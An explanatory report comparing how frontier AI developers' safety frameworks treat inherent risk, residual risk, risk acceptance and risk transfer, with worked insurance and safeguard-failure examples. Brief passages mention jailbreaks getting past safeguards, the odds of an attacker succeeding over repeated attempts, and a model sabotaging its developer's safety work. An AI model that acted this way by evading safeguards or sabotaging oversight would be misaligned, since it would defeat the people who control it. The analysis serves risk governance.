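# Residual risk and risk transfer in frontier AI safety frameworks

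## How risk management separates inherent, residual and transferred risk

Inherent risk is the risk of harm an activity carries without counting any safeguards. A safeguard, which many documents call a control or a mitigation, is any measure that lowers the probability or severity of harm. Residual risk is the risk of harm that remains after an organisation has put its safeguards in place, regardless of who would pay for that harm. Risk transfer moves the financial loss to someone else through an insurance policy or an indemnity (a contractual promise to cover another party's losses). The organisation's retained loss is the amount it still has to pay after the transfer.

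Frontier AI developers build the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The best known are Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Each publishes a safety framework, a document in which the company names the severe harms it wants to prevent, such as large cyberattacks or help with biological weapons, and sets out the tests and safeguards it will apply. The frameworks rely heavily on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability at which a company must assess a model further or add safeguards. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) reviews the literature on each stage of risk management and concludes that emerging practice in frontier AI does not fully match established risk management and may even undermine it. This is partly because standards bodies wrote most AI-specific risk standards for narrow systems.

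### What the standards define

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes ISO 31000, which gives guidance on managing risk in any kind of organisation, and a companion vocabulary, ISO 31073, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). ISO defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives". The effect can be good or bad, and the objectives are those of the organisation managing the risk, although a note relates them to the needs of all stakeholders. The vocabulary has no entry for inherent risk. It defines residual risk as the "risk remaining after risk treatment", where treatment is any process that modifies risk. According to one note, residual risk can contain risk that nobody has identified, so a total based on a list of known hazards is at best a lower bound. Another note allows "retained risk" as a synonym,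 which blurs the difference between the harm that remains and the financial loss the organisation still has to bear.

The source for inherent risk is COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, a US body sponsored by accounting and finance associations. COSO covers enterprise risk management, which looks at all of an organisation's risks together instead of department by department. Its definition, which appears in NIST's *Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), gives the purpose as "managing risk in creating, preserving, and realizing value". Management And Accounting Web's summary of COSO's 2016 draft lists inherent, target and residual risk among the things a company should assess. CPA Exam Coach's *BAR07-21 ERM*, an accountancy revision card, distinguishes target residual risk, the amount management wants to be left with, from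 actual residual risk, the amount it gets. The State of Tennessee's *Inherent and Residual Risk*, a guide for public managers, compares inherent risk to water above a filter, management's controls to the filter, and residual risk to the smaller pool underneath.

The best-known American guidance specific to AI is the voluntary *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the severity of its consequences, including those for individuals, communities, society and the planet as well as for the organisation. NIST uses ISO's definition of residual risk and adds a point missing from ISO's vocabulary, that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". NIST says that documenting this risk makes the provider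 think through what deployment involves and warns the people who will use the system.

NIST leaves each organisation to set its own risk tolerance, meaning its readiness to bear risk in pursuit of its objectives. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) then calls for a demonstration that a system's residual risk stays within that tolerance. NIST makes an exception for systems that present unacceptable risk, for example where catastrophic risks are present. Development and deployment of these systems should stop in a safe manner until the organisation can manage the risk sufficiently, but NIST does not specify what counts as sufficient. NIST is now revising the framework. A banner later added to its *Executive Summary* (2023) notes that the White House told the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity programmes and climate change. These removals do not affect the passages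 on residual risk.

### The register, the owner and the four responses

Organisations record risks in a risk register, a table with one row for each identified risk. The template in NIST's cybersecurity guidance has columns for a description of the risk, its likelihood and impact, the exposure (likelihood multiplied by impact), the chosen response and its cost, the owner and the current status. An organisation can add columns for the residual risk after the response and for its target residual risk. NIST considers "I'm worried about floods" too vague to analyse. A usable description traces the risk from cause to consequence. For example, a hurricane causes a storm surge, the surge floods the data centre, and the company loses revenue while its file servers are down. By that standard, "misuse" alone would be too vague for an AI developer's register.

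Each system and department keeps a risk register, and staff merge the registers into a profile of the whole enterprise for senior executives. Witte (2026), in *Enterprise Impact of Information and Communications Technology Risk*, a draft that NIST released in October, applies this method to information and communications technology generally. NIST's announcement, *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026), lists "super intelligence" among the fields covered and gives the aim as stating technical risks in financial, mission and reputational terms that executives can compare with other risks. That is sensible for allocating a budget, but it also means that an injury to someone outside the organisation can be reported to executives as an estimate of legal costs and bad press. This is avoidable, since NIST defines cybersecurity risk to include adverse effects on individuals, other organisations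 and the nation, but somebody has to keep those effects visible when the registers are merged.

The Bureau of Indian Standards defines a risk owner as the person or body with "the accountability and authority" to manage a risk. A risk owner needs both, so a safety lead who will take the blame for an accident but cannot delay a launch is not one in this sense. Ownership differs from risk acceptance, which is the decision by an authorised person or body to go ahead with a known residual risk. ISO/IEC 27005, the information security guidance from ISO/IEC (2022), covers the two under separate headings, one for the risk owners' approval of a treatment plan and the next for acceptance of the residual risks.

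An acceptance threshold is the level of residual risk above which an activity may not proceed. It is useful only if someone could tell when the activity had crossed it. In NIST's email example, a statement of general risk appetite might be that the service should work for the large majority of the day. The corresponding tolerance is that no interruption lasts more than five minutes in core hours, which an engineer can check by timing interruptions.

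NIST lists four ways to respond to the risks of AI systems. An organisation can avoid a risk by not starting the activity or by withdrawing from it, which also means forgoing the benefit. It can also reduce the risk with safeguards, transfer the financial loss, or accept the risk as it stands. Most decisions combine these responses, because safeguards rarely remove a risk entirely and somebody has to accept what is left.

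The other standards list different responses. COSO's draft had five, adding the option to pursue a risk, according to a summary by Management And Accounting Web. ISO has seven, including taking on more risk to gain an opportunity, an option that reflects its inclusion of good surprises in its definition of risk. Both use "share" where NIST uses "transfer", and "share" is arguably the better word because the buyer of a policy nearly always keeps part of the loss. How far an arrangement distributes a risk can also depend on how clear and reliable it is, according to a note in the Bureau of Indian Standards text. For example, an insurer that disputes a claim or cannot pay it has taken over very little of the risk.

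### A support agent with an insurance policy

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to handle support requests from business customers and change their accounts when needed. Without safeguards, the agent would make 20 serious errors a year, each costing a customer $200,000, and the company would have to reimburse every loss. The inherent risk is 20 × $200,000, or $4m a year.

The company adds safeguards. A human must approve any change the agent cannot undo, and software blocks unusual requests. Errors fall to five a year, so the residual risk is 5 × $200,000, or $1m a year.

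The company then buys insurance that pays 80% of each loss above a $50,000 deductible, which is the initial part of a loss that the policyholder always pays. On a $200,000 loss, the insurer pays 80% of $150,000, or $120,000, and the company pays the other $80,000. Over five such losses, the company transfers $600,000 and retains $400,000, not counting the premium.

| Stage | Errors a year | Total loss | Company pays | Insurer pays | Customers harmed |
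|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 | $4,000,000 | $4,000,000 | $0 | 20 |
| Safeguards | 5 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 | 5 |
| Safeguards and insurance | 5 | $1,000,000 | $400,000 | $600,000 | 5 |

The policy changes who pays for errors but, unlike the safeguards, not how many occur, so five customers still suffer one. It protects the company against a bad year. Twelve errors would cost the company $2.4m without the policy, and $960,000 plus the premium with it. The policy doesn't save the company money on average, since an insurer that expects to pay out $600,000 a year must charge at least that much to stay in business.

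The company could also retain the same loss with no safeguards at all. Under a more generous policy, with no deductible and 90% cover, it would pay $20,000 on each of 20 errors, again $400,000 in total, but 20 customers would be harmed instead of five. The insurer would now expect to pay $3.6m a year. In practice the premium should therefore discourage this, but only if the insurer knows the safeguards are missing and charges for the added risk.

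All these figures are yearly averages, so they don't distinguish regular small losses from rare disasters, a difference that matters a good deal for frontier AI. NIST's formula for exposure multiplies the loss by its probability. Five errors that are certain to happen and lose $200,000 each therefore come to $1m, the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of a $1bn disaster.

### When transfer counts as treatment

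In the table, residual risk stays at $1m after the company buys insurance, but under ISO's definitions an accountant could fairly record it as $400,000. The vocabulary from the Bureau of Indian Standards counts sharing a risk with another party, by insurance or other contract, as a form of treatment. Residual risk is whatever remains after treatment, so the insurance lowers it.

Deducting insurance payouts from the risk is harmless when the losses are the firm's own. Suppose the agent's errors instead destroyed the company's own order records, costing $200,000 each time, and hurt nobody else. The company wants to stay solvent and keep trading, and the insurer's payment helps it do so. The $400,000 figure then fairly states what the company stands to lose before premiums, and a finance director who recorded $1m would be overstating the threat to the business.

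The $400,000 figure is misleading once customers are considered. It correctly describes the company's position, but a regulator or customer who read that residual risk had fallen by 60% would expect fewer accidents. The same mistake can affect the decision to launch. If the company's acceptance threshold is $500,000 a year, the agent fails at $1m with safeguards alone but passes when the insurance policy reduces the figure to $400,000, even though it makes as many errors as before.

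Contracts can further reduce the company's losses. If the customers' terms of service cap the company's liability at $20,000 per error, and the cap holds up in court, the company pays $100,000 a year even without insurance, and the customers bear the remaining $900,000. ISO describes sharing as an "agreed distribution" of risk. The customers at least signed the terms, but a bystander injured by the agent's error has not agreed to bear any of the risk.

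NIST's AI guidance supports both views of whether transferring a risk reduces residual risk. The framework quotes ISO's definition, under which transfer should reduce it. The *AI RMF Core* describes negative residual risk as "the sum of all unmitigated risks", which leaves open whether an insured risk counts as mitigated. In the companion playbook, NIST's *Manage* treats residual risks as those an organisation has chosen to accept or transfer. It suggests that organisations record which risks they have accepted and which they have transferred, and disclose them to downstream buyers and users. It also advises them to review insurance policies, warranties and contracts for requirements on risk transfer. On this reading, the support agent has a residual risk of $1m, with a note that an insurer will pay $600,000 of it. A customer would want to see the risk reported this way. However, the playbook's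 suggestions are voluntary, and NIST plans to update it after revising the framework.

Writers on AI safety have mostly drawn on a different tradition. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which covers how to address safety in standards, defines risk by the probability and severity of harm. Ziosi and colleagues prefer it to ISO 31000 for frontier AI because they see protecting human life and physical integrity as the main objective. They therefore use the term "mitigation" instead of "treatment", and they leave out transfer and acceptance because these "do not themselves reduce harm". Under Guide 51's definition, an insurance policy cannot lower risk at all. The two traditions disagree mainly about whose losses count as the risk, and less about insurance itself.

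Insurance can help prevent harm. An insurer may require human approval before it will write the policy, and quick payment may keep a customer in business who would otherwise have failed. Where that happens, the number of errors or the damage per error falls, and the company can record the improvement as the effect of a safeguard. The transfer of $600,000 does not itself reduce the harm any further. Insurance could also increase harm if a company becomes careless because it no longer fears the bill. ISO notes that risk treatment can create new risks.

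### Whether anyone can measure inherent risk

The figure for inherent risk, in the first row of the table, is the least reliable. The company can count the five errors a year once the agent is running, but nobody will ever observe the 20, because no sensible company would run the agent without controls. Practitioners object to inherent risk because every organisation has some controls, so a figure for risk with none describes a situation that does not exist. NIST gives this as its reason for preferring the term "current risk", meaning risk that management has already addressed at least in part.

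The objection has some force even against the simple example, because "no safeguards" could mean no approval step, no passwords or no staff to notice a complaint. The choice affects how good the safeguards look, but residual risk stays at $1m. If the true starting point was eight errors a year and not 20, the approval step and the filter prevented three errors a year instead of 15, a reduction of about 38% and not the 75% the company believed.

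Usage can also vary within a single document. In explaining its register template, NIST first describes inherent risk as the risk that would exist without any intervention by the organisation. A few lines later, it allows that after the first round of assessment, people use "inherent" for the risk before the next response, with earlier safeguards already in effect. Two companies could therefore fill in the same column and mean different things by it.

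The baseline for inherent risk has to be specified, but it doesn't have to be a world without any controls. It could be the agent with the approval step and the filter switched off and everything else unchanged. The gap between that baseline and current risk shows how much depends on those two safeguards. A register that records only current risk loses this information. An activity that was never very dangerous and a very dangerous one held in check by a single filter can both show five errors a year, but the second becomes much more dangerous if the filter fails. The text from the Bureau of Indian Standards notes that controls do not always have the effect people intended or assumed.

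On balance the reply seems right, and it is stronger for software than for most things. A bank cannot leave its vault open for a month to measure its losses, but a company can run a copy of its support agent on simulated customers with the safeguards off and count the errors. Frontier developers can do something similar with a model before they add filters to it. However, such a test only measures what the model does in the simulation, so developers need another source for the number of people who would try to misuse it in the world. Some protections, such as training a model to refuse dangerous requests, are also part of the model itself, so anyone who reports an inherent risk has to say whether they measured it before or after that training.

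## Which of these distinctions the developers' frameworks make

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all test how dangerous a model could be, add safeguards, and then judge the risk that is left. Only Google names both inherent risk and residual risk as stages. OpenAI uses the term residual risk but not inherent risk. Anthropic uses neither, although its "remaining absolute risk" means much the same as residual risk. None of the three frameworks in force since spring 2026 gives a figure for the residual risk the company would accept.

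### Google's five steps

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, covers Google DeepMind's models. It has five steps: risk identification, inherent risk assessment, risk mitigation, residual risk assessment and risk acceptance determination. Google repeats these steps as appropriate on different versions of a model, before and after release.

In the identification step, Google names four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and a combined area for automated AI research and misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers did not intend). Google works out the main foreseeable paths from a model to severe harm, then sets a Critical Capability Level, the minimum capabilities a model would need to cause that harm. Version 3.1 added lower Tracked Capability Levels for harm that is significant but not severe.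 These exist for weapons and misalignment but not for cyberattacks or manipulation.

The inherent risk assessment compares a model's capabilities with these levels. Testers give the model extra tools and computing power to approximate what a determined user could get out of it, and an alert threshold slightly below each critical level shows when a model is getting close. This is narrower than inherent risk in a risk register, which combines likelihood and impact. Google measures what the model can do at this stage and considers how often people attempt misuse at the residual stage. The assessment still gives a usable baseline. Google lists safety training among its mitigations, so its inherent risk should describe the model without that training.

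If a model reaches none of the levels, Google considers it acceptable for further development and deployment and does not assess residual risk. The reasoning is that if every known path to severe harm needs certain capabilities, a model without them cannot contribute much to that harm, so there is little risk for safeguards to remove. This holds only if Google has found the important paths and its tests detect the capabilities a model has. Alert thresholds help with the testing problem, but they do not help find missed paths. Google has no tracked level for cyberattacks, so a model that could help cause significant but not severe cyber damage also passes without a residual assessment, although Google has other safety practices for risks outside the framework.

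Once a model reaches a level, the requirements depend on how Google plans to use it. For misuse, Google must find the residual risk acceptable before external deployment, but not before internal use. Google reasons that background checks and access restrictions already deal with misuse by insiders. A misaligned model, however, could do damage without leaving the company. For models that reach the levels for AI research or misalignment, Google therefore also requires the finding before high-risk internal deployment, such as using the model to automate AI research or build security infrastructure. It does not require the finding for further development in any risk area.

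A separate condition covers the security of the model's weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy. It applies to development as well as deployment. Google can meet it by applying the security level it recommends for that capability, or by judging that the existing security is adequate, for example because it matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google can also meet it by deciding that the benefits of releasing the weights openly outweigh the risks, and this option sets no upper limit on the risk.

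Google judges whether residual risk is at an "acceptable level" by weighing considerations that include how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, what other public models can do, and how often people have attempted similar misuse. It sets no numerical threshold. At a critical level it also requires a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the risk has fallen to an acceptable level, but this relies on the same undefined term. Two reviewers could agree that a filter stops 99% of dangerous requests and still disagree about whether to release the model, and the framework gives them no way to settle it. Google wants mitigations to be proportionate, "balancing safety with innovation", and acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis, so nobody outside the company can check the result.

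### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's own policy is its *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company's practices meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. When it published the new framework, OpenAI (2026) said the *Preparedness Framework* was still the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

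The *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans to release the model. This is stricter than Google's approach, which requires only the security condition for development past a critical level.

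OpenAI first applied the Critical threshold in 2026. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might be Critical for cybersecurity, and *Path to Astra* confirmed on September 1 that it was. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI responded with stronger safeguards for release, so the Critical threshold requires more protection but does not rule out deployment.

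Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the *Preparedness Framework* and that its new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead. In late September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Ideally these documents would be full safety cases, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". OpenAI said it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

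The *Frontier Governance Framework* replaces High and Critical with numbered risk tiers. Cyber offence, weapons and loss of control (humans losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model) have three tiers each. For weapons, a Tier 1 model offers little beyond a search engine, a Tier 2 model gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat, and a Tier 3 model could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. Harmful manipulation has no tiers yet, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release may deal with it better than tests beforehand. Despite their name, the risk tiers mostly describe capability, so a Tier 3 model behind strong safeguards could carry less residual risk than a Tier 2 model with none.

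OpenAI considers the scale and probability of harm when it assesses residual risk, and it incorporates "appropriate safety margins". As an example, it says that it has treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out. It also treats the abilities it draws out of a model in any single attempt as a lower bound, since users may later find better tools and techniques. Both are sensible precautions against underrating a model's capabilities, but neither specifies how far below the acceptable level the residual risk must be.

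If residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, OpenAI does not deploy the model unless further safeguards reduce the risk enough. When the risk is acceptable, the company records its justification and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification might no longer hold. Recording these conditions lets staff check later whether any of them has occurred.

OpenAI's rule against deployment still depends on what "acceptable" means. The severe risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths, or to $1bn of property damage or losses, in a single incident. These figures define which harms count, but not how likely such a harm must be for OpenAI to refuse to deploy. An acceptance threshold would need both a severity and a likelihood, for instance no more than a one-in-100,000 chance per year of an incident that kills more than 50 people.

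### Anthropic's remaining risk and its benefits

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 8, 2026) has four capability thresholds, covering known chemical and biological weapons, new ones, misaligned systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. For each threshold, Anthropic lists the safeguards it plans to adopt regardless of what other companies do and, separately, those it thinks the whole industry would need. It does not commit to adopting the industry-wide safeguards unilaterally.

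Anthropic's threshold for automated research has the most precise definition. Anthropic considers it met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automated research, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubled progress means two normal years of progress in one. A company's progress in a year combines growth in computing power with gains in algorithmic efficiency, so if each normally improves threefold, a normal year's progress is 3 × 3, or ninefold, and a doubled year's is 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Models that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost would also meet the threshold.

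Anthropic has since said that it has met this threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, quotes a November 10 securities filing in which the company based its determination on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged that this model had not met the threshold but said the assessment was uncertain. Zinner points out that the two statements are compatible, because the system card concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. Testing one model therefore cannot settle whether Anthropic has crossed this threshold, whereas Google's inherent risk assessment relies mostly on such tests.

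For each threat, Anthropic analyses "remaining absolute risk", which it explains as the risk left after its mitigations. "Absolute" means the total risk its models pose, whatever other developers' models might do. Anthropic publishes this analysis every three to six months in a Risk Report, the latest being its *Risk Report* (2026), from August. It promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if the model adds little to the risk from other developers' models.

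Anthropic then makes a risk-benefit determination, explaining whether and why it believes the benefits to the world justify the risks. This determination replaces an acceptance threshold. The previous generation of the policy, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels". According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the research organisation GovAI, Anthropic had also committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before models reached the next capability level. Anthropic dropped this general commitment in February 2026, arguing that if one careful company stopped while others continued, the world could be less safe. It kept narrower commitments to delay development in certain competitive situations, and Anthropic (2026) adds that the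 company remains free to pause whenever it thinks that appropriate.

Some arguments support the change. The 2025 policy didn't define "acceptable" with a number either, and a company that must publish its reasons for thinking the benefits outweigh the risks may reveal more than one that only declares a risk acceptable. People also ordinarily weigh benefits when deciding whether to take a risk.

Still, the change weakened the commitment. A threshold rules out a launch if the risk is large enough, however valuable the product, while a risk-benefit test allows a larger expected benefit to justify a larger risk. The company also judges the benefits of products it intends to sell. The old pause commitment came with lists of required safeguards, so outsiders had at least some chance of noticing if Anthropic went ahead without them, but they can't check a freedom to pause in the same way.

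### Who accepts the risk

Anthropic is the clearest about who decides. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, give final approval to each Risk Report and make the "ultimate determination" on whether the assessment is adequate and on any deployment or development plans that follow. They then send the decision, the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in the company's governance. The board and the trust must both explicitly approve the report, but only if a comparison with other companies' models plays a major role in the decision to go ahead.

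According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across the company, assesses residual risk and recommends to OpenAI's leadership whether a model is safe enough to deploy. AINews reported that leadership makes the final decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework* says that a model with acceptable residual risk "may be approved", but it doesn't name an approver and refers readers to an appendix of the older policy. It gives the directors of OpenAI's Irish subsidiary oversight of these risks for EU purposes, which is not the same as approving a launch.

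Google assigns risk acceptance to "the appropriate governance function". Its one-paragraph section on governance mentions legal, compliance and safety reviews with escalation procedures but names no person, post or committee, so the decision could lie with a safety board or with the executive whose product is waiting to launch.

Under Anthropic's arrangement, a regulator would know whom to question after an accident. But the chief executive is also responsible for the company's revenue, so the decision is still exposed to commercial pressure. The separate officer, the reporting to the board and the trust's role in choosing outside reviewers partly offset this.

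### Insurance and liability in the texts

The words "transfer", "insurance", "indemnity", "liability" and "compensation" do not appear in version 3.1 of Google's framework, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* or version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework. Transfer is the only one of NIST's four responses to risk that the companies leave out.

A few passages come close to discussing risk transfer. OpenAI uses $1bn of losses as a measure of how bad an incident would be, but doesn't discuss who would pay for those losses. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, such as deployment partnerships, for consistency with the safety policy, not for how they divide losses.

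The advantage of this silence is that a company can't make a model acceptable under any of the three frameworks by insuring it, as the owner of the support agent could. This is because the developers define the risks by harm to the world, as ISO/IEC Guide 51 does, and count only safeguards as reducing them. The drawback is that nobody applying the frameworks has to ask whether the people harmed could be compensated. The companies may still have insurance, since businesses usually arrange it through their finance and legal departments and one would not expect a safety framework to mention it.

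### Scoring the frameworks on 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the non-profit SaferAI, made the most detailed comparison across the industry in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They assessed the frameworks that twelve companies published after promising to do so at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit. Their 65 criteria come from an earlier proposal by Campos and colleagues, which adapts practices from industries such as nuclear power and aviation.

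The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing and evaluating them, treating them, and governance. The researchers scored each company on each criterion from 0% (no mention) to 100% (the highest possible standard), for a total of 780 scores, and published the supporting quotations and their reasoning. One researcher scored the first three groups and another scored governance, then two more reviewed everything for consistency. Wording such as "we may consider" scored lower than a firm commitment.

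Anthropic scored highest at 34%, followed by OpenAI at 33%. Google DeepMind scored 20%, the median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest at 8%. Stelling and colleagues calculated that a company adopting the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median, so the low scores are not simply due to standards that no company could meet. The gap was largest in governance, where such a company would score 75% and the median company scored 20%.

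Risk tolerance was among the weakest areas. The researchers wanted each company to state the maximum risk it would accept, as a combination of probability and severity, but none did. Meta scored highest for setting a tolerance, at 22%, followed by OpenAI at 16% and xAI at 13%. Almost all the others scored below 10%. No company documented a process for choosing its tolerance, such as seeking public input.

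Several companies did describe the harm they wanted to prevent. Meta named catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, including widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. The *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, a far higher threshold than the 50 deaths or $1bn in OpenAI's newer document. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 10% on the criterion for combining severity with probability, because it was unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept. That is also unclear for the harms in the newer document.

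All the scores predate the 2026 frameworks. The researchers assessed version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which still referred to acceptable levels of risk. They marked Google down for declining to attach acceptance criteria to misalignment. Google added an acceptance rule for misalignment in version 3.1, but the rule uses the same undefined "acceptable level" as the others, which is the larger gap.

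Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their study measures documents rather than practice, so a company can score well on promises it breaks, or badly because its framework is thin even though its engineers are careful. They give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card despite committing in its framework to share evaluation results. They also concede that they checked whether a process was present, not how good it was, so a company could earn credit for a capability threshold set too high to catch anything. They reply that they chose practices companies ought to document publicly, and that without independent audits outsiders cannot tell whether a well-written framework reflects good practice.

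Given this objection, the scores are poor evidence of how safe a company is, and other rankings support that conclusion. Meta scored 21% here, just ahead of Google DeepMind, but AI Lab Watch, which also considers research output and other documents, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The scores are much stronger evidence of what companies have committed to, because a commitment has to be written down before anyone can hold a company to it. The researchers disclose that SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, which came third with 24%.

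### How other developers compare

The rows for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA in the table below are based on the study by Stelling and colleagues and describe the companies' frameworks at the time the researchers scored them. The study's risk treatment category covers safeguards and monitoring, so it does not record whether these five companies mention risk transfer. The study's closest evidence on who accepts the risk is whether a company describes an executive risk officer.

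| Developer | Inherent risk | Residual risk | Acceptance threshold | Acceptor | Transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Named step, based on capability | Named step, with a safety case at critical levels | "Acceptable level", no number | "Appropriate governance function" | None |
| OpenAI | No named step; capability tiers | Assessed, with safety margins | "Acceptable levels", no number | Leadership, advised by Safety Advisory Group | None in *Frontier Governance Framework* |
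| Anthropic | No named step; capability thresholds | "Remaining absolute risk" | None; benefits must justify risks | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | None |
| Meta | Threat scenarios for each catastrophic outcome | Must fall to "moderate levels", undefined | Outcomes to prevent, no probability | No risk officer described | Not scored |
| Microsoft | Capability tests meant to match realistic attackers | Retests models with safeguards on | Scored below 10% | Similar role mentioned without detail | Not scored |
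| Amazon | No concrete threat scenarios | Retests models with safeguards on | Scored below 10% | No risk officer described | Not scored |
| xAI | Critical steps in major risk scenarios | Little evidence that safeguards suffice | Over 100 deaths or $1bn for misuse, no probability | No risk officer described | Not scored |
| NVIDIA | Likelihood × severity × observability | Little evidence that safeguards suffice | Scored below 10% | No risk officer described | Not scored |

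Microsoft and Amazon come closest to measuring the difference that safeguards make. Both commit to evaluating a model again once its safeguards are in place, which allows a comparison like the one between the first two rows of the support-agent table. But neither company states a tolerance to compare the second measurement with. Amazon also had the highest score for protecting model weights, 74%, with nearly three pages on its security infrastructure.

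Only NVIDIA's framework gives a formula for scoring risk. It multiplies likelihood by severity, as in NIST's exposure calculation, and then by observability. Stelling and colleagues found no apparent link between these scores and particular risk scenarios, so it is unclear what a given score would mean for a launch decision.

Meta and xAI are more specific about harm. xAI listed five steps by which someone could use AI to make a biological or chemical weapon, and named a level of deaths and damage for misuse, though it set no tolerance for loss of control. Both companies also addressed what happens if their safeguards fall short. Meta committed to stop development, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios, so the commitment might not cover a model that only matched a dangerous one already on the market. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down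 the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves it free to keep the system running.

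## How residual risk is estimated once safeguards are in place

Judging whether a risk is "acceptable" or "unjustifiable" requires estimating it first. An estimate starts from a threat scenario, which specifies who does what with a model and what harm follows. For example, a safety team might consider a criminal group with little technical skill that uses the model to shut down a hospital's computers for a week.

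For each scenario the team needs the probability that it would happen in a given year with the safeguards off, the share of cases that every safeguard would miss, and the severity of the harm in the cases that get through. The product is the residual risk from that scenario, and the total is the sum over all of them:

Residual risk = sum over scenarios of (probability without safeguards × share missed by all safeguards × severity)

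Severity needs its own estimate because safeguards can lower it too. Anthropic found in limited testing that most jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safeguards) also make the model's answers worse. Severity is harder to estimate when the harm is indirect. Anthropic worries about sabotage by its own models mainly because sabotage could make a later catastrophe more likely. It treats a 50% proportional increase in that likelihood as about half as bad as the catastrophic risks themselves. For example, if sabotage raised the chance of catastrophe from 2% to 3%, the extra percentage point would carry half the expected harm of the original 2%.

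The team also has to decide what counts as a case. Suppose the safeguards let through one dangerous request in 1,000. An attacker who needs a single answer and can try 1,000 times has about a 63% chance of getting it, but one who needs 30 different answers has almost no chance unless one trick works every time. For biological weapons, Anthropic expects a non-expert to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about "universal" jailbreaks that work across a whole subject, though it admits it has no confident view on whether one long session could be enough. The team therefore has to convert the miss rate per request into a miss rate per attempt at the harm before putting it into the formula.

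### Three safeguards and a common cause

Suppose a scenario has an inherent risk of 1% a year, leaving severity aside. The developer has trained the model to refuse, put a filter on its answers, and hired staff to review suspicious accounts. Each safeguard misses 10% of cases. If they fail independently, so that a failure in one makes failure in the others no more likely, all three miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of cases, or one in 1,000. The residual risk is therefore a thousandth of the inherent risk, or 1 in 100,000 a year.

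The safeguards may share a weakness, however. The developer might have built all three from the same incomplete list of dangerous topics, or one configuration error might switch off both the filter and the logs that the reviewers read. Suppose a common cause of this kind defeats all three in 5% of cases. The share they miss is then 5% plus one in 1,000 of the other 95%:

0.05 + (0.95 × 0.001) = 0.05095

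Multiplying that by 1% gives a residual risk of about 5 in 10,000 a year, about 50 times the earlier estimate. If the scenario would kill 1,000 people, expected deaths rise from 0.01 to about 0.5 a year.

| Safeguards | Common cause | Share all of them miss | Residual risk a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | None | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| Three | 5% of cases | 5.1% | About 5 in 10,000 |
| Four | 5% of cases | 5.0% | About 5 in 10,000 |
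| Three | 1% of cases | 1.1% | About 1 in 10,000 |

A fourth safeguard with the same weakness barely reduces the risk here, although it would cut the risk tenfold if all failures were independent. Reducing the common cause from 5% to 1% of cases cuts the risk by almost four-fifths.

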